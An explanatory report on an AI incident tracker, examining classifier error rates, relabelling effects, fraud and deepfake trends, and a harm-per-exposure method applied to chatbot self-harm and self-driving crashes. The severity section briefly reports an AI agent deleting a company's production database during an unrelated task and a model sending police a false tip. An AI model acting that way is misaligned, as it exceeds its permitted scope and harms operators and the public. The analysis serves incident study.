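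The distortion is worse for rare categories. With the same error rates, a category that truly makes up 1% of incidents would appear to make up almost 11%, and most of the incidents assigned to it would belong elsewhere. Constant errors are therefore more likely to distort a category's share than the direction of its trend.

Lambros and Wilson found large differences of this kind between categories. Of the incidents that the classifier filed under prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions to a model), 93% belonged there, compared with 13% of those filed under weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings. The classifier put too many incidents into a few crowded categories, but its ranking of categories by frequency stayed close to the ranking from the reviewer's labels, with a correlation of 0.918. They used the measured error rates to correct the counts and widen the margins of uncertainty.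 The tracker would need a much larger set of human-checked incidents to do the same, since ten are too few to include one from each of its 24 subdomains.

One of the tracker's charts sorts incidents by their highest rating in any harm category, so a single exaggerated rating can make an incident appear more severe. Adding categories can therefore increase the number of apparently severe incidents even if the harm is unchanged. If each category had an independent 1% chance of a false rating of 4 or 5, about 10% of harmless incidents would appear severe with ten categories, and about 12% with thirteen.

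Changing the model can create a false trend. In the fraud example, the first model gives a share of 24% when the true share is 20%. A better model that correctly labels 90% of fraud and mislabels 5% of other incidents as fraud would give 22%. If the tracker used the first model for older incidents and the second for newer ones, fraud would seem to decline. Mengesha and colleagues note that stable biases cancel out between periods only if the measurement method stays fixed. Relabelling every incident with the new model removes this problem, although even a single model may make more mistakes on newer kinds of incident, such as those involving agents.

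In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative said it would relabel the whole database with an updated model and prompt. Indirect evidence suggests it has done at least part of this. The export of 10 June had ten harm categories, but according to the tracker's timeline page in November, all incidents were rated in thirteen, which would require running the severity step again. The initiative does not say on that page which model produced the current labels or whether that model used the revised prompt.

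The larger validation study had not appeared on the tracker's pages by late November, and the pages differ in how they describe the existing evidence. On the main page, *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. On the timeline page, it describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts, and adds "article forthcoming". Both statements can be true if the second rests on the ten-incident pilot, but the timeline page does not mention how small that test was.

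## What the labelled incidents show about harm from AI

The largest group of incidents in the tracker involves people misusing AI on purpose. In a snapshot of about 1,200 incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 426 (35%) under malicious actors, and 329 of those were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Failures and limitations of AI systems came second, at 22%. Among incidents from 2025 alone, malicious actors accounted for 57%. The snapshot is undated but probably comes from autumn 2025, since Atherton logged incident numbers 1153 to 1253 between August and October of that year.

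The tracker's November 2026 overview page, also by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, has the same ranking. It gives no percentages for the domains, but malicious actors made up 38% of the June 2026 export that Giudici and colleagues analysed.

| Label | About 1,200 incidents (2025) | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 51% | About half |
| Pre-deployment | 2% | 2% |
| EU level 1, unacceptable risk | 3% | 5% |
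| EU level 2, high risk | 35% | 26% |
| Most common purpose of the AI system | Deepfake video | Deepfake video |

The drop in high-risk incidents probably comes from relabelling. If the newer page covers all 1,600 incidents in the tracker, the number of high-risk incidents fell from about 425 to about 415 while the tracker added about 400 incidents. Without relabelling, almost none of the new incidents could have been high-risk. The models also did worse on EU risk level than on any other taxonomy in the June 2026 pilot, so neither percentage is very reliable.

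The ranking of fraud is more reliable because the AI Incident Database's editor, Atherton, reached a similar one by hand. He put 22 of the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 in a group for scams using synthetic media, and 27 of 148 in a similar group in his next roundup. Scams were the largest group both times. His groups are narrower than the tracker's subdomain, so his percentages can't be compared with the tracker's.

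### Trends to 2025

Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved in incidents. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those for all three combined, according to Booth. Reports of malicious use rose eightfold from 2022, while incidents overall grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. In 2025, incidents involving human-computer interaction, such as delusions linked to ChatGPT, also rose, while those involving misinformation and discrimination fell.

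On the tracker's current timeline page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. The share of incidents that the model labelled as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share it labelled as caused by humans.

Over the same period, the share of incidents that the model attributed to weak capability or robustness fell, which can happen even when the number of such failures rises. If a database recorded 40 failures among 100 incidents in one year and 60 among 300 in a later year, the share would fall from 40% to 20% while the number of failures rose by half. A surge in deepfake scams can lower the share even if other systems are as reliable as before.

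The trend in misinformation is less clear. An older version of the page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, reported that the share of incidents involving false or misleading information had risen every year since 2022. Booth reported a fall in 2025, and the current page no longer mentions a rise. Relabelling or more complete data for 2025 could explain the difference. Even a real fall would not show that fewer fakes were circulating, because deliberate disinformation is classified under malicious actors.

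Journalists and aid organisations have used these results. In February 2026, Atherton described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and The Guardian covered his analysis that month. An Irish Examiner story about the same analysis quotes Mylius's calculation that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation had been the largest category in 11 of the previous 12 months. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) also used the tracker's output in its *World Disasters Report 2026*. The report is about harmful information, including misinformation and disinformation, which the federation says undermines access to aid and puts its staff and volunteers at greater risk.

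### Severity and national security

The model has rated only one incident above 1 (negligible) for direct environmental damage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page. The Initiative's *Timeline* of subdomains shows no more than three incidents in any year for the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm.

Both results are largely due to rating incidents one at a time, which leaves out harm that builds up over many events. The electricity data centres use is an example, because no single query or training run causes damage that a reporter could describe as an incident. The low numbers are therefore almost no evidence of how much environmental or economic harm AI causes.

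Cyberattacks are also rare in the tracker, even though they are separate events. Thompson reports in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* that experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put them, together with weapons development and mass harm, among the three most severe risks of the next five years. The experts were forecasting, while the tracker records past incidents, so the two can differ without either being wrong. News coverage is also a poor source for cyberattacks, because victims may keep them quiet and outsiders often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

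The number of recorded incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page. The total number of incidents grew by about half that year, so the share of these severe incidents rose by only about a third. The initiative's *Number of People Affected* page also reports a sharp rise in 2024 in high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk. However, an incident can expose people to risk much more easily than it can harm them. For example, a million people could see a deepfake advertisement on a large social network, and a few dozen could be defrauded by it.

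Incidents with a high national security impact rose from 10 in 2023 to 29 in 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact* page. The June 2026 pilot did not test these ratings, and the counts are so small that a few wrong ratings would noticeably change the increase.

According to the same page, incidents attributed to fully autonomous AI have fallen every year since 2022, and humans controlled the system in most cases. The agent incidents of 2026 have made this finding out of date. Atherton's batch for February to April included seven failures of AI agents or coding tools, such as an agent that deleted a company's production database while working on a different task. Ortutay's timeline also includes the intrusions disclosed from July onwards and the false tip that the Philadelphia police received from a model meant to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen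 web pages.

### What a rising count means

Thompson presented the tracker's data to the US standards agency NIST under the heading "Related incidents are growing rapidly", with a note that most harm from AI goes unreported. The number of recorded incidents can grow for three reasons: people report a larger share of incidents, people use AI more, or each use becomes more harmful. If use tripled, harm per use halved, and the share of incidents that reach the database doubled, the number would triple (3 × 0.5 × 2) even though each use had become half as harmful.

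Atherton told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the rise. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share accounts for the growing coverage of AI, but news stories are a poor measure of how much people use AI.

Incidents also differ greatly in size. Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million. It counts as one incident in the fraud total, the same as Incident 1339, in which the owner of a play school in India lost about $1,080 to a scam that used a cloned voice.

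Mengesha and colleagues, including Mylius, published a method in 2026 for separating these factors. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for that harm to occur) separately for two periods, and divides one by the other to get harm per exposure. The direction of the two trends gives one of four trajectories:

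| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The best evidence of how much harm AI has caused is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst must leave the question unclassified. The incident database supplies only a minimum estimate of the harm.

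### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example asks about conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates how many times a year the chatbot encourages these thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so the researchers built an estimate in three steps:

1. **Users.** They combined figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of traffic to AI sites and its share of users in the US. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
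2. **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to every chatbot and every month.
3. **Harmful responses.** From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

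| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Matching entries rose sixfold while the estimated harm per conversation fell by almost half. Someone looking only at the entries would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous for these users. The method classifies the trajectory as mitigating, although the estimated number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million.

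Of the 12 entries, six concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three report safety tests, and three are broad accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The language model that matched the entries estimated that together they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two of the broad accounts. The two entries from 2024 represented two harms. Under their procedure, the researchers report a trend from the database only if each period has at least three matches, so the rise from 2 to 12 would not qualify.

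The raw count from the OECD's monitor is even less reliable. Its matches rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and broad accounts, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### How certain is the improvement?

The researchers gave the mitigating trajectory a weight of 58.6%, the escalating trajectory 9.8%, and unclassifiable 31.6%. To get these weights, they treated each harm estimate as uncertain by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each draw.

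The weights include a deliberate penalty for uncertainty, so they are not plain probabilities. The method counts a draw as unclassifiable if either trend is almost flat, then adds weight to that category when the draws disagree about a trend's direction. Without this second step, the same inputs would give mitigating a weight of about 82%, escalating about 14%, and unclassifiable about 4% instead of 31.6%.

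The estimate of 243 million weekly users is close to the total number of US adults who use the internet, about 249 million, and probably counts people who use several chatbots more than once. Such double counting would have little effect on the ratio of harmful to relevant conversations. The researchers calculated harmful conversations by multiplying relevant conversations by a rate of bad responses, so an error in the number of users changes both figures by about the same proportion.

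The improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results. The assumed rate of bad responses is constant until July 2025, and all of the later fall comes from two updates to OpenAI's models. OpenAI tested the models on deliberately challenging conversations, which may not resemble ordinary ones. The researchers also note that models can get worse over long conversations, and that people who died by suicide had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. If the new models improved less in such long conversations than in the tests, the method would overstate the improvement in the conversations that matter most.

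Applying OpenAI's figures to other companies matters less for the direction of the trend. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT had about 60% of users. If it also had about 60% of relevant conversations throughout the year, and its rivals had not improved at all, the overall rate of harmful responses would still have fallen from 60% to about 44%. But this average could hide a rising rate among teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases and heavily use companion chatbots such as Character.AI.

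### Where the method gives no answer

The method works better when reporting the harm is mandatory. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles, and the number relevant to the researchers' question rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose faster, from an estimated 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The researchers gave the mitigating trajectory a weight of 91%. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, but it would have to be about 70% too high to cancel the improvement.

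Deliberate harm is much harder to classify, because attackers do not report how often they try and nobody records most failed attempts. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, it was unclear even whether harm had risen or fallen. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the fall at large firms mostly to noise and changes in who supplied the data, and they left the question unclassified.

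Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition also could not be classified, although the harm is usually accidental. The American Civil Liberties Union documented about two cases a year, and no public source records how many facial recognition searches state and local police run.

Deepfake investment scams, which belong to the tracker's largest category, also could not be classified. AIID entries about these scams rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, but the estimated number of victims behind the 2025 entries ranged from 23 to 970,166. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, which is probably an undercount because many victims cannot tell when AI was used. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation.

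The larger gap was in the data on exposure. The researchers needed to know how many deepfake scams reached people in the US, including those that people ignored, but found only scattered figures from security companies. They thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses, which would make the trajectory mitigating, but they had too little evidence to classify it. The eightfold rise in reported malicious use therefore cannot show whether a typical deepfake scam has become more or less likely to succeed. The FBI first included a section on AI in its report for 2025, so its figures for AI-related complaints can't be compared year on year until it publishes the report for 2026.
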